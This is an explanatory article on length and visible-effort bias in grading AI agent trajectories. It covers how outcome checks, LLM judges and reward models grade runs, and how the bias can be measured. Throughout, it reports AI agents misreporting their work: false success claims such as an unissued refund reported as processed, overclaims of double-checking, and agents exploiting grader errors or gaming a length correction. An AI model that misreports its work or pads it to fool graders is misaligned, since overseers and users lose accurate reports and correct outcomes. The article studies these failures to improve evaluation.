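# Length and visible-effort bias when grading AI agent trajectories

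## How agent runs are recorded and graded

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by acting through software. It takes an action, such as searching, reading a file, running a test or issuing a payment, and uses the result to decide what to do next. Very often, another language model then grades the run. Developers use the grades to compare agents, to pick the best of several attempts and to train new agents. Effort bias is a grader's tendency to give a run a higher grade for visible work that neither improves the result nor gives more reason to trust it. These grades are wrong, and an agent trained on them may learn to make its work look diligent.

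### The record of a run

A trajectory is the full record of one agent run: the agent's reasoning, its tool calls (the actions it takes through software), the tools' outputs, and the final report to the user. Trajectories can be long. The test set in *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains tool-using runs of 2 to 64 turns, with a median of 9. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) covers runs of up to 100 steps by agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, with a screenshot at every step. In that collection, the failed runs were markedly longer than the successful ones.

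A run's result is separate from its record. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends with the message "Your flight has been booked". The result in that case is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

Suppose a customer asks a shop for a $40 refund, the shop's rules entitle her to it, and an agent handles the request. The run could go in any of these ways:

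| Run | What the agent does | Tool calls | Money refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Looks up the order, checks eligibility, refunds $40 | 3 | $40 |
| B | Makes the same three calls, then repeats the lookup five times | 8 | $40 |
| C | Makes eight read-only calls, issues no refund, reports "verified and processed" | 8 | $0 |
| D | Looks up the order, checks eligibility, refunds $30 by mistake, re-reads the record, pays the missing $10 | 5 | $40 |

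B actually made its five extra lookups, and they added nothing. D is also longer than A, but its extra calls were useful, because without the second look at the record the customer would be $10 short. So a grader can't treat every call beyond the third as waste.

Runs like C occur in practice. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this pattern false success and describes an airline agent that announced a $686 refund that did not appear in the database. Among 1,730 failed runs from a public leaderboard of simulated customer-service tasks, Advani counted 616 false successes and 753 honest failures, in which the agent admitted that it could not finish or handed the case to a person. The rest were ambiguous. Advani sorted the runs by pattern matching on the closing message, which agreed with human labels on 91.5% of a 200-run sample. In a second benchmark, AppWorld,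 where agents work with simulated email, shopping and payment apps, the typical false success closely resembled run C. The agent read the state of the environment, changed nothing and claimed completion.

### Who grades, and what each grader can see

The simplest grader is an outcome check, a program that inspects the final state of the environment. A well-known example is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates retail and airline customer service. When the conversation ends, its program compares the database with the single correct end state and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed. The run scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. Extra lookups don't affect the score because they don't change the database. For software tasks, the grader usually runs a test suite on the agent's code.

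In the refund example, a check on the total amount refunded would pass A, B and D and fail C. A stricter check that required the whole database to match, as in τ-bench, might well fail D too, since the ledger would hold two payments where the correct end state has one. B gets no credit for its repeated lookups, so effort bias cannot affect the grade.

The drawback of an outcome check is that it doesn't cover how the agent reached the result. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the shop's policy by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still pass. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined τ-bench runs by three models and found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the reported successes. A language model did most of that grading, so the range includes its mistakes, though Cao and colleagues also analysed 131 cases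 by hand. They also criticise scoring a success in 20 turns the same as one in 3, even if the customer had to take part in all 20.

A more practical limit is that somebody has to write the check. Sun and colleagues observe that hand-written checks cover only a handful of curated tasks and can't be used on stored trajectories whose environment no longer exists. For some tasks, nobody knows how to write a check. Anthropic's guide gives research reports as an example, because whether a market survey is comprehensive depends on what the reader wants it for, and experts may disagree. In all these cases, a person or a model has to read the agent's work and judge it.

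**Human graders** usually get the full record. For *AgentRewardBench* (2025), six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning of web-browsing agents and marked whether each run succeeded, caused side effects or got stuck in a loop. Sun and colleagues had three people label every run independently and sent disagreements to two senior reviewers. They also told annotators to fail any answer that the agent had not obtained or verified through the environment, even if it was correct. This rule is defensible, and it gives careful graders good reason to look for signs that the agent checked its answer.

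The labelling took roughly 800 hours for 1,019 runs, or about 47 minutes of human time per run. Even at that pace, people struggle with some of the relevant judgments. Redundant actions are what separate B from A, but *CUARewardBench* (2025), another collection of computer-use runs, largely left them out of its labels because its annotators found them much harder to identify reliably than incorrect actions.

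**An LLM judge** is a general large language model prompted to grade. The prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026) is typical. It contains the instruction and the trajectory, along with directions to act as a neutral judge, consider whether the steps are logical and reach the goal, and write an analysis followed by a verdict of true or false. LLM judges are attractive because they are cheap. *Agent World Model* (2026), a project that trains agents in synthetic environments, puts the added cost of using GPT-5 as a judge at about $1.80 for a training step of up to 1,024 samples.

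Whoever builds an LLM judge decides what it can see. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares six methods for judging agents that operate phones, which range from showing the judge only the last screen to showing it the whole sequence. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) took correct runs from a simulated refund desk and inserted one fault into each, such as skipping the required eligibility check before the refund. For four of the six kinds of fault, the final reply to the customer stayed word for word the same, so a judge that saw only the reply could not tell the faulty run from the correct one.

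On those four kinds of fault, a judge given only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the kind. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so these rates don't show partial detection. The rates had to be roughly equal because the judge's input was identical for the faulty and correct runs. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

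The second judge also had a weakness: it often missed invented claims. Some of the faulty runs ended with one, such as a statement that the agent had cancelled a subscription, when the record showed no cancellation. Mohammadi used four such sentences. The judge caught one of them every time and the other three only once in 42 attempts. These results come from one small model on one simulated desk, so the rates may not carry over to stronger judges. Still, a judge given the whole record may not compare the agent's report with it, and in run C only that comparison, or a look at the database, reveals the problem.

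In the refund example, a grader who sees only the final report cannot prefer B to A if both reports read the same. The grader would have to see the record to notice B's extra work and be impressed by it. A grader who sees only the report can still be impressed by effort that it mentions, as with the word "verified" in C. Even the full record does not show everything in the environment. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), on agents that use graphical interfaces, notes that the decisive evidence is sometimes in a system setting that no screenshot displays, and that human evaluators also have trouble with such cases.

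**Reward models** do a similar job, but a developer first trains them to predict the preferences or scores attached to a set of trajectories. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) started from tasks with a known outcome score. They let an agent branch out from many intermediate points, averaged the final scores that each point led to, and trained a language model to predict that average from the record so far. The trained reward model needs no outcome check, and they could use it on tasks outside its training set.

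Any of these graders can score trajectories singly or in pairs. In single-run scoring, the grader sees one trajectory and gives it a mark or a pass/fail verdict. In pairwise scoring, it sees two trajectories for the same task and chooses the better one. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes pairwise scoring as the standard approach for LLM judges of agents. Wang and colleagues use pairs with the same request and available tools, so that only the agent's conduct differs. They show each pair to LLM judges in both orders because a judge may favour whichever trajectory comes first. Pairwise scoring can reveal a preference for long runs that pass/fail verdicts would hide. A and B might both pass, but a grader that has to choose between them can base its choice only on the five lookups.

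### What the grades are for

The most familiar use of grades is to rank agents. A benchmark such as τ-bench runs each agent on many tasks and averages the grades, and developers and buyers compare the averages. The ranking depends on the grader. When Cao and colleagues disqualified successful runs with hidden violations, the ranking of their three models changed.

Developers can also use grades to pick the best of several runs, a method usually called best-of-N. The agent attempts the same task N times, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer delivers the one with the highest score. *SWE-World* (2026) reports results for this method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The agent solved 55.0% of the bugs with one attempt at each. It solved 68.2% when it made eight attempts and the grader was a model that predicts test results without running the tests. With two other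 graders it solved only 59.4% and 59.6%, so much of the gain depends on the grader.

Selecting among attempts with a poor grader can give worse results than not selecting at all. Xia and colleagues selected among five attempts on nine kinds of task. A single attempt without selection scored 52.7 on average. Selecting with their best reward model raised the average to 61.5, but selecting with an LLM judge that had no special training, and was small by current standards, lowered it slightly to 52.1. In the refund desk example, if the agent's attempts include both A and C and the grader favors long, careful-looking records, it picks C and the customer gets no money.

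The third use is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make its behaviour in the high-reward attempts more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate the right behaviour. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) describes how developers first trained language models on human feedback, then increasingly on rewards that a computer can calculate, and more recently applied reinforcement learning to agents in areas such as software engineering.

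The most common reward for agents is a single grade for final success. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) notes that this gives every step in the run the same credit, whether it was useful, redundant or mistaken. If B earns a 1, its fifth repeated lookup gets the same credit as the refund itself. Some developers add rewards for individual steps, often from LLM judges, which puts a grader's opinion of the work directly into training. Others have an LLM judge mark the run against a list of criteria and use the total as the reward. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained this way exploited the grader's errors and earned more reward without doing the task any better.

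*Agent World Model* compares agents trained with three sources of reward: an LLM that read only the trajectory, code that checked the outcome, and an LLM that read both the trajectory and a list of changes to the environment. The agents rewarded by the trajectory-only LLM did worst. This suggests that the quality of the grader affects how well the trained agent performs, but it doesn't show effort bias specifically, since a trajectory-only judge can go wrong in many other ways.

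The three uses often share a grader. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) notes that the same score can rank candidate runs or supervise training, so a bias that people tolerate in a leaderboard may later affect a training reward. For the refund desk, the first question is whether a grader scores B above A, or C above an honest failure in which the agent admits that it issued no refund. The second is whether training on those grades would make an agent's runs more like B or C.

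## When a preference for effort is a bias

Scoring B above A is a mistake, but some work does deserve credit, such as D's second look at the record. A definition of effort bias therefore has to separate work that deserves credit from work that is merely visible.

### The definition

Take a run and keep its result the same. Keep the evidence for that result the same too. Then add visible work and see whether the score rises. If it does, the grader has an effort bias, and its size is the average rise over many such pairs:

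effort bias = average of (score with the added work − score without it)

This definition is counterfactual because it depends on what score a run would have received if it had differed in only one respect. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) defines a reward model's response to any feature of a text in the same way, and explains why comparing average scores for texts with and without the feature doesn't measure that response. For example, if negative film reviews happen to contain more typos than positive ones, a reward model's average scores for the two groups may differ widely even though sentiment has no effect on its scores. *CoLD* (2025) applies the same logic to reward models that grade mathematical solutions step by step. It holds correctness fixed, varies length, and attributes the remaining change in score to length.

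For agents, the condition about evidence is needed because an extra step can change how confident a grader should be in the result without changing the result itself. If an agent refunds $40 and then checks the ledger against the order, the check doesn't change the refund, but it gives the grader better grounds to believe the amount is right, so a higher score may be fair.

B's repeated lookups change neither the refund nor the grounds for believing in it, so any points that B gets over A are bias.

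D deserves credit for the re-read because the result would have been different without it. But that credit doesn't put D above A. Both customers got $40, and D's extra calls repaired a mistake that A never made. A grader who ranks D first because the recovery looks conscientious also has an effort bias.

C needs a different comparison, with a run that makes one read-only call instead of eight, issues no refund, and ends with the same message. Eight reads are no better evidence than one that a refund was issued, so if the eight-call version scores higher, the difference is effort bias. If both versions get the same high score, the grader has accepted the false message, which is a separate problem.

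Wang and colleagues use "Effort Bias" to describe a judge's tendency to mark down direct answers and favour tool calls on requests where the tools don't help. *BabelJudge* defines trajectory-length bias as a preference for the longer run whether or not its extra steps add value. Both are special cases of the definition above, provided that "value" includes evidence as well as results.

### Effort as evidence

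A grader often can't see the result of a run, and then it may be reasonable to treat checking as a sign of success. Suppose 60% of runs succeed, and a final check appears in 80% of the successes and 40% of the failures. Out of 100 runs, 48 successes and 16 failures have a check, so 75% of the runs with a check succeeded. Only a third of the other 36 runs did. A grader who can't see the results is therefore right to give higher marks to runs with a check here.

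Now suppose every agent learns to show a check 95% of the time, whether or not the run has gone well, and the success rate stays at 60%. In 100 runs, the check appears in 57 successes and 38 failures, so runs with a check succeed 60% of the time, the same as runs overall. A grader who still takes a check to mean a 75% chance of success overestimates that chance by 15 percentage points.

Bayes' rule gives the general pattern:

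odds of success after seeing a check = odds before × (share of successes with a check ÷ share of failures with a check)

Before a grader sees a check, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. In the first case the likelihood ratio is 2, so a check raises the odds to 3, or 75%. In the second case the ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 1.5, or 60%. A check can also lose its value as evidence gradually. If half the runs come from each kind of agent, seeing a check raises the probability from 60% to about 66%.

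So the same grading rule can be sound for one population of agents and biased for another. Examining the grader alone can't establish that it is free of effort bias, and a rule that worked on last year's agents may fail on this year's. Even in the first population, a grader is biased if it overreacts to a check, for example by treating it as near-proof when it justifies only 75% confidence. If the grader can see the database, the check adds no information about the refund.

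The economists Frankel and Kartik (2019) model this kind of decay in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. In their model, an evaluator observes an agent's natural behaviour plus an adjustment the agent makes to please the evaluator. The adjustment grows with the agent's ability to game the rule and with the weight the evaluator puts on the behaviour. As the weight rises, differences in behaviour increasingly reflect gaming ability. The paper connects this to the original form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues (2020) reach an extreme version of this result in *Learning from Manipulable Signals*. In their model, an agent can secretly manipulate a performance measure, and as both sides become very patient, the evaluator gets no useful information from the measure.

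Frankel and Kartik note that a signal can stay fully informative if better agents find it easier to produce more of it. A passing test suite comes closer to this condition than the word "verified", which an agent can write just as easily whether or not its code works. An agent with working code can show a pass immediately, while an agent with broken code has to fix the code or rig the tests first.

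Effort made to earn marks can also be useful. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, give the example of a student who can raise a test score by studying or by cheating, and argue that it is a mistake to call both gaming. The second case above assumed that the extra checks fixed nothing. If they had led agents to repair a quarter of the failures, the success rate would have risen to 70%, and the grader's preference would have helped somewhat.

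Whether checks are informative for today's agents is an empirical question, and for coding agents there are some numbers. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 3,000 runs in which six models each attempted the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified. They recorded whether the agent wrote a test file of its own:

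| Model | Successes with a test file | Failures with a test file | Bugs solved, all runs | Bugs solved, runs with a test file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.5% | 97.8% | 63.4% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 92.3% | 82.5% | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.9% | 79.7% | 74.4% | 75.6% |

The last column is calculated from their counts. For Kimi, seeing a test file doesn't change the probability of success, as in the second case above. For the other two, it raises the probability by one to three percentage points. Across all six models, runs with a test file succeeded slightly less often than runs without one (67.0% against 68.7%), mainly because GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the bugs but wrote test files for only 2.4% of them.

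Chen and colleagues also ran four of the models with instructions that encouraged or discouraged new test files. The number of bugs fixed changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant. These figures concern whether the agent wrote a test, though, and a grader may learn more from reading what the test found.

A broader measure of checking gives the defence more support. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) studied 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents and measured the share of steps each agent spent on validation, such as running tests or reproducing the bug. Agents with a higher share tended to solve more bugs (correlation 0.50), although one agent solved 78% with almost no validation. The correlation is between agents, so it is of little use to a grader choosing among runs by the same agent.

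Whether reviewing goes with higher or lower accuracy can even depend on the model. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compared written solutions to mathematical and scientific questions and found that less reviewing went with higher accuracy for most models, but the reverse was true for Claude. A grader who rewards visible review would therefore misjudge most of those models, though not Claude.

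### Hard cases

Suppose the agent in A compares the ledger with the order after paying, and they match. Like B's repeats, this check changed nothing, but it would have exposed the error if the agent had paid $30. It therefore adds evidence, and the credit should depend on how likely it was to catch a mistake.

The likelihood that a further check will correct an error may be low. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined what eight reasoning models do after they first reach an answer to a mathematical problem. More than 90% of the further reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models used between 16.8% and 47.8% of their tokens on these reflections, which raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Some of the unchanged answers were wrong, so a model's confirmation of its own answer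 is weak evidence that the answer is right. Still, a single quick lookup before a payment may well be worth making even if it rarely finds a problem.

A check that the shop's procedure requires is part of the task, even when skipping it wouldn't change the outcome. The customer in the example was entitled to her refund, so an agent that skipped the eligibility check would have paid her the same $40. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a measure called Completion Under Policy, which credits a run only if it succeeds and complies with policy. Under that measure, the agent needs the first eligibility check to get credit, but a second adds nothing unless the rules require two.

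An agent that runs a test, sees it fail and submits its work anyway deserves no credit for diligence, since it acted as if it had never run the test. The grader should lower the score, because a failed test is evidence that the work is wrong. Crediting the test run would be similar to an error Wang and colleagues noticed in judges, which tended to reward any retry after a failed tool call, even an exact repeat. If the test had passed, the grader could still use the pass as evidence about the result, even though the agent would have ignored a failure.

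A long search can be justified. Suppose an agent reads forty product catalogues to find out whether a company ever sold a certain part, and only the last one mentions it. Reading the other thirty-nine wasn't padding, because any of them might have held the answer. If the agent instead finds nothing and reports that the part was never on sale, the search is the only support for that claim. Reading forty different catalogues then justifies more confidence than reading four, whereas reading the same catalogue forty times would be padding.

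### Why raw correlations don't show the bias

Hard tasks take more steps, and agents fail them more often. Long runs will therefore fail more often than short ones even if the extra steps do no harm.

Several studies have found that failed attempts tend to be longer than successful ones. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), failed runs by three coding agents were on average about 20 to 74 steps longer than successful ones. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that failed runs were longer on every dataset but one. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning models' wrong answers were longer, but left open whether hard questions lead to longer answers or the extra reasoning introduces errors.

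In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, failed runs were longer than successful ones for each of the 19 agents, by 14% to 112%. Nearly every agent attempted every bug, so Mehtiyev and Assunção could also compare runs on the same bug, using the 416 bugs that some agents solved and others didn't. In this comparison, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs, and they were longer on 63% of the bugs. But the better agents may also be the ones that habitually take more steps, which would confound the comparison. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* compared different solutions to the same question and found that shorter ones were generally more accurate. It studied written reasoning without tools, so the result may not apply to agents.

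These correlations all describe agents, and testing for effort bias by correlating a grader's scores with run length would pick up the same confounds. A pool might contain 100 easy tasks that take 10 steps each, with 90 successes, and 100 hard tasks that take 40 steps each, with 30 successes. A perfect grader would pass 90% of the short runs and 30% of the long ones, and so appear biased against long runs. A biased grader that also passed 60 of the 70 long failures because they looked thorough would pass 90% of both groups and appear neutral. In a different pool, where a strong agent takes 40 steps and a weak one gives up after 10, the perfect grader would appear to favour long runs. Detecting the bias requires pairs of runs that differ only in the displayed work.

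### Padding, ritual checks and overclaims

Padding is steps that the agent really took but that add nothing, like B's repeated lookups. A grader can find it by comparing the calls. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) had several models check 292 web-browsing runs for unnecessarily repeated actions and compared their answers with expert labels. The models scored 84% to 90% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. So models can recognise obvious repetition when asked about it, and a judge that prefers a padded run may have noticed the padding without counting it as a fault. Subtler redundancy is harder to recognise, as the annotators of CUARewardBench found.

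A ritual check is a verification step that the agent actually performs but that could not change what it does next. Suppose the agent at the refund desk pays $30 and then compares the payment with its own note, "refund $30", without looking at the order. The payment and the note will match even if $30 is the wrong refund for that order. To spot a ritual check, a grader has to ask what the agent would have done if the result had been different, and a list of calls may not show that.

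Tests that an agent writes for its own code raise the same difficulty. Chen and colleagues found that these files contained substantially more print statements than assertions, which raise an error when a condition is false. A test made only of print statements can finish without an error even when the code is wrong. The agent may still learn something from the printed values, but a grader who only counts test runs can't tell whether it did.

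An overclaim is a report of work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. For example, an agent writes "I double-checked the amount" after looking at the order once. This takes no extra steps, and a grader can catch it by comparing the report with the record. Overclaims often come with false success, as in C, but either can occur alone. An agent that falsely says it double-checked may have refunded the right amount, and an agent that missed an error message when issuing a refund may wrongly conclude that the refund succeeded.

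In their rubric for planning tasks, Wang and colleagues give the lowest score to any run that claims to have used a tool it never called, and they treat inefficiency as a milder fault. That ranking seems right, because a false claim can persuade the user to skip a check that nobody has made, which is worse than wasting time and money on padding.

### Grading errors that resemble effort bias

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "agreement bias" for models' tendency to approve flawed agent behaviour. A grader with this leniency may pass C, but it would also pass a version of C with a single call, because its scores are too high at every level of effort. Pass/fail verdicts can make leniency hard to separate from effort bias, because a grader that passes nearly everything has no room to reward extra work.

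In pairwise grading, a preference for the first position can also look like effort bias if the trajectory with more visible effort always comes first. If each pair appears in both orders, a judge that only favours the first position will pick each trajectory once, while a judge with a strong effort bias will pick the one with more visible effort both times.

Some graders also become less accurate as their input grows. In Wang and colleagues' tests, accuracy dropped sharply on inputs above 32,000 tokens, and several graders did worse than chance. A preference for longer runs is unlikely to explain these errors, because Wang and colleagues balanced the pairs for length. In most task families, the better and worse runs had almost the same average length (6,523 and 6,554 tokens in one set of hard planning tasks). More likely, the graders lost track of what had happened in the runs. That can lead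 them to reject good long runs as well as accept bad ones, whereas effort bias favours the run that shows more work.

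## How the bias can be measured

Two runs rarely differ only in the work they display, so researchers have to build pairs that do, or try to correct for other differences between existing runs.

### Padding a correct run

The most direct method is to take a good run, add steps that achieve nothing, and ask a judge to choose between the two versions. *BabelJudge* includes a probe of this kind. It starts from good reference answers and damages them in controlled ways, so nobody has to label which version is better. Four kinds of damage cut sentences, shuffle them, change numbers or delete names. The fifth repeats sentences, which makes the answer worse but also longer. The agent version appends repeated steps to a correct run, much as B repeats A's lookup. The measure is a simple proportion:

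trajectory-length bias = times the judge picks the padded run ÷ times the judge sees a padded pair

A judge that sees 50 pairs in both orders gives 100 verdicts. If 30 of them favour the padded run, the bias is 30%.

*BabelJudge* defines this agent measure but gives no judge results for it. Its only results are for written answers graded by one judge, a compressed version of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5. That judge picked the padded answer 7.5% of the time in English, 25% in Hindi, and 17.5% in Arabic and Swahili. Each figure comes from 40 verdicts on 10 reference answers, padded at two levels and shown in both orders. So the gap between English and Hindi is 3 verdicts against 10, too few to conclude much about languages.

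The published figures also cast doubt on whether length swayed the judge. Across all five kinds of damage in English, 37 of its 200 verdicts were wrong, and its choice changed with the order of the answers on 37 of the 100 pairs. If the judge declared no ties, as the rounded figures suggest, each of those 37 pairs contains exactly one wrong verdict, and together they account for every error. The Hindi figures show the same pattern, with 33 errors and 33 changed choices. In both languages, then, the judge never preferred a damaged answer in both orders. Its errors all came from picking the same position twice, which looks more like a position effect or guessing than a stable preference for length.

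*BabelJudge* also combines its measures into one reliability score, which it multiplies by

1 − 0.7 × max(0, 2v − 1)

where v is the share of verdicts that favour the padded answer. The penalty is zero until v passes 50%. At 60% it takes off 14%. As a result the judge's score is slightly higher in Hindi (0.714) than in English (0.700), although it picked the padded answer more than three times as often in Hindi. There is a case for the cutoff, since a judge that can't tell the versions apart will pick the padded one half the time without favouring length. But a judge at 40% is still wrong on two verdicts in five, and the combined score won't show it.

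The main weakness of a padding probe is that its error rate combines a preference for length with ordinary error. On the other four kinds of damage, the judge was wrong about 21% of the time in English and 14% in Hindi (again assuming no ties), so it erred less often on padding than on other damage in English and more often in Hindi. Determining whether a judge favors length also requires measuring how often it errs when the better item is longer.

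### Accuracy split by length

This measure takes pairs with a known better item and separates them by which item is longer:

length bias = accuracy when the better item is longer − accuracy when it is shorter

Suppose a judge picks the better run in 90 of 100 pairs where that run is longer, and in 60 of 100 pairs where it is shorter. Its length bias is the difference, 30 percentage points, and its overall accuracy is 75%. If the better run were longer in nine out of ten pairs, the judge's accuracy would be 87%, but its length bias would still be 30 points.

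*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to models that judge answers to questions about images, with human preferences as the standard. On one benchmark, GPT-4o had a length bias of 32.9 points. The paper also split the pairs by informativeness, meaning how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply. GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% of the time when they preferred the less informative one, a gap of 59.0 points. Its overall accuracy was about 66%, but people preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs. With equal numbers of each kind, its accuracy would have been about 56%.

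Zou and colleagues then built a version of the benchmark in which the two answers had nearly equal lengths. The informativeness gap fell to 44.6 points, so length did not explain most of it. When asked the question directly, the judges often gave the answer that people preferred, but they then chose the other one when judging. Similarly, a grader of agent trajectories might ignore the number of steps but still favour runs with steps that look like checking. Matching pairs for length, as Wang and colleagues did, keeps length from distorting the accuracy figure but can't show whether a judge would have favoured the longer run.

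A split by length can mislead if one group of pairs is harder to judge than the other. For example, when the shorter run loses, it may usually be because it stopped halfway, which is easy to see. When the longer run loses, it may usually be because of one wrong amount in step 30, which is easy to miss. A judge unaffected by length might then score 95% on the first group and 65% on the second, and the difference would be counted as a 30-point length bias. Using human preferences as the standard also hides any bias that people share with the judge, because those preferences are treated as unbiased by definition.

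*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) deliberately builds both kinds of pair, matching long correct reasoning with short incorrect reasoning, and short correct reasoning with long incorrect reasoning. This doesn't fully equalise difficulty between the two groups, because the benchmark also contains questions that every sampled model got wrong. For these questions, the correct item is only a final answer and the incorrect item is a long argument by a strong model, so the pairs all fall in the group where the shorter item is better. The judge also has no reasoning to check on the correct side, so it might choose the long argument partly because it offers evidence, not just because it is longer.

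*JudgmentBench* (2026) goes further and reverses the lengths. In its original comparisons, the output built to be better was also the longer one 99.3% of the time, so the effects of length and quality could barely be separated. The researchers made new versions with the length advantage reversed and showed them to annotators who had judged the originals. The share who preferred the better output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, or from 20.3 points above an even split to 6.3 points below it. If length helps the longer output equally in both cases, it accounts for half of the 26.6-point fall, which is 13.3 of the original 20.3 points. Everything else accounts for the remaining 7.0.

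The 13.3 points aren't all bias, though. Shortening an excellent answer can remove some of what made it excellent, and *JudgmentBench* acknowledges that its calculation doesn't separate length bias from real quality. Length bias is easier to isolate in agent runs, because researchers can add repeated lookups to a run without changing the original steps.

### Comparing a run with its twin

Mohammadi's refund desk shows how to make such comparisons. The measure is

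paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

A script that always follows the shop's written procedure produces the clean runs. A second program changes one step and then reruns the edited list of calls in a fresh copy of the environment, so every tool output is a real response to the call above it. There are six types of fault. The agent

- looks up the order again instead of reading the refund policy
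- asks for the policy on an invented product
- skips the eligibility check
- refunds an amount that the check did not authorise
- stops before it has refunded anything or passed the case on
- adds an invented promise to its reply.

With 50 runs of each type and 100 clean ones, the test set has 400 runs.

A judge that read only the request and the final reply flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong outcome. Mohammadi had verdicts on the clean originals for 84 of these faulty runs, 50 of which had stopped early. The judge flagged all 50, but it also flagged 17 of their originals, a net gain of 33. The other 34 runs had the same replies as their originals, so they added nothing to the gain. The judge's paired discrimination, which is the net gain divided by the number of pairs, is therefore 33 ÷ 84, or +0.393. For faults that left the outcome correct, the judge's detection rate was 45%,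 but its paired discrimination was only +0.048.

A smaller, 8-billion-parameter judge did even better on the usual measure, catching 99% of all faults, because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. Its paired discrimination was about zero (−0.012), while the larger model scored +0.829 when it saw every step and was told to check each one.

The judge's instructions also affected its score. The step-checking judge's perfect record on the four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged gives it a score of +1.00. The same model scored +0.69 when it could see all the steps but was told to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to. A measured bias therefore describes a model with a particular prompt. Raw detection rates can also change for reasons unrelated to the runs. When Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test on newer serving software, the highest detection rate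 on those four types fell from 76% to 26%, but paired discrimination was zero both times.

Mohammadi did not test padding, but the design could probably be adapted. In place of the faulty twin, the program would insert extra read-only calls into a run and replay it, leaving the result and the reply as they were. The measure would become

padding effect = share of padded runs passed − share of their unpadded originals passed

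If a judge passes 70 of 100 original trajectories and 82 of their padded versions, the padding effect is 12 percentage points. The experimenter can check the set-up by using a judge that sees only the reply, because the padding effect for that judge should be zero.

The original runs would need to include faulty ones. The step-checking judge passed all 100 clean runs, so padding could not have raised the marks it gave. Marks have more room to rise on run C, which contains a false refund claim. If a judge accepts that claim in 20 of 100 runs with one lookup and in 35 of 100 with eight, padding has caused it to miss 15 more failures.

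The effect could also be negative. The step-checking judge's instructions give an example of a fault in which the agent calls the order lookup a second time when it needs the refund policy. When Mohammadi let a real agent run the desk, this judge flagged four runs that a rule-based checker had passed, and all four repeated a call. So this prompt might lead the model to penalize padding, whereas a prompt that asks only whether the agent was thorough could lead it to reward padding.

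Real agents go wrong in ways that artificial twins don't reproduce. Of the real agent's 60 runs, 13 failed the automatic checks, all because the agent stopped early. The step-checking judge caught only 6 of these, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops that the program had inserted. The seven it missed ended with an answer that read like a resolution, whereas the inserted early stops always ended with a holding message. Artificial padding may also be too easy to spot, since a real agent would seldom make the same call five times in a row for no apparent reason.

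### Controlling for length statistically

When the runs already exist and nobody can replay them, the remaining option is to estimate the effect of length and subtract it. The best-known case comes from the evaluation of chatbots. AlpacaEval puts 805 instructions to a model and to a baseline model, and an LLM judge estimates how likely each of the model's answers is to be the better one. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to these verdicts:

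log-odds of a win = model's strength + length effect × length difference + adjustment for the instruction's difficulty

The length difference passes through a function that flattens out, so an extra thousand words count for little once an answer is already much longer than the one it is compared with. Setting the length term to zero and recalculating gives the corrected win rate. Suppose the strength term is 0.2, the length term is 0.6 and the instruction term is zero. The log-odds of winning are then 0.8, a win rate of 69%. Without the length term they are 0.2, a win rate of 55%.

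The correction made the benchmark much harder to game. Without it, the baseline model's win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. With the correction, those rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The ranking of models also came closer to the one from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. The correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

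Dubois and colleagues also found a way to cheat the correction. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters except where the full answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. Nearly all the losses were then very short answers, so the regression attributed the losses to length and discounted them. The correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large length effects reduced it to 12.2%. A simpler correction, which averages the win rates for longer and shorter answers, was far easier to cheat because a few answers can decide one of the two averages. An agent might exploit a similar correction by giving up after one step on any task it was likely to fail.

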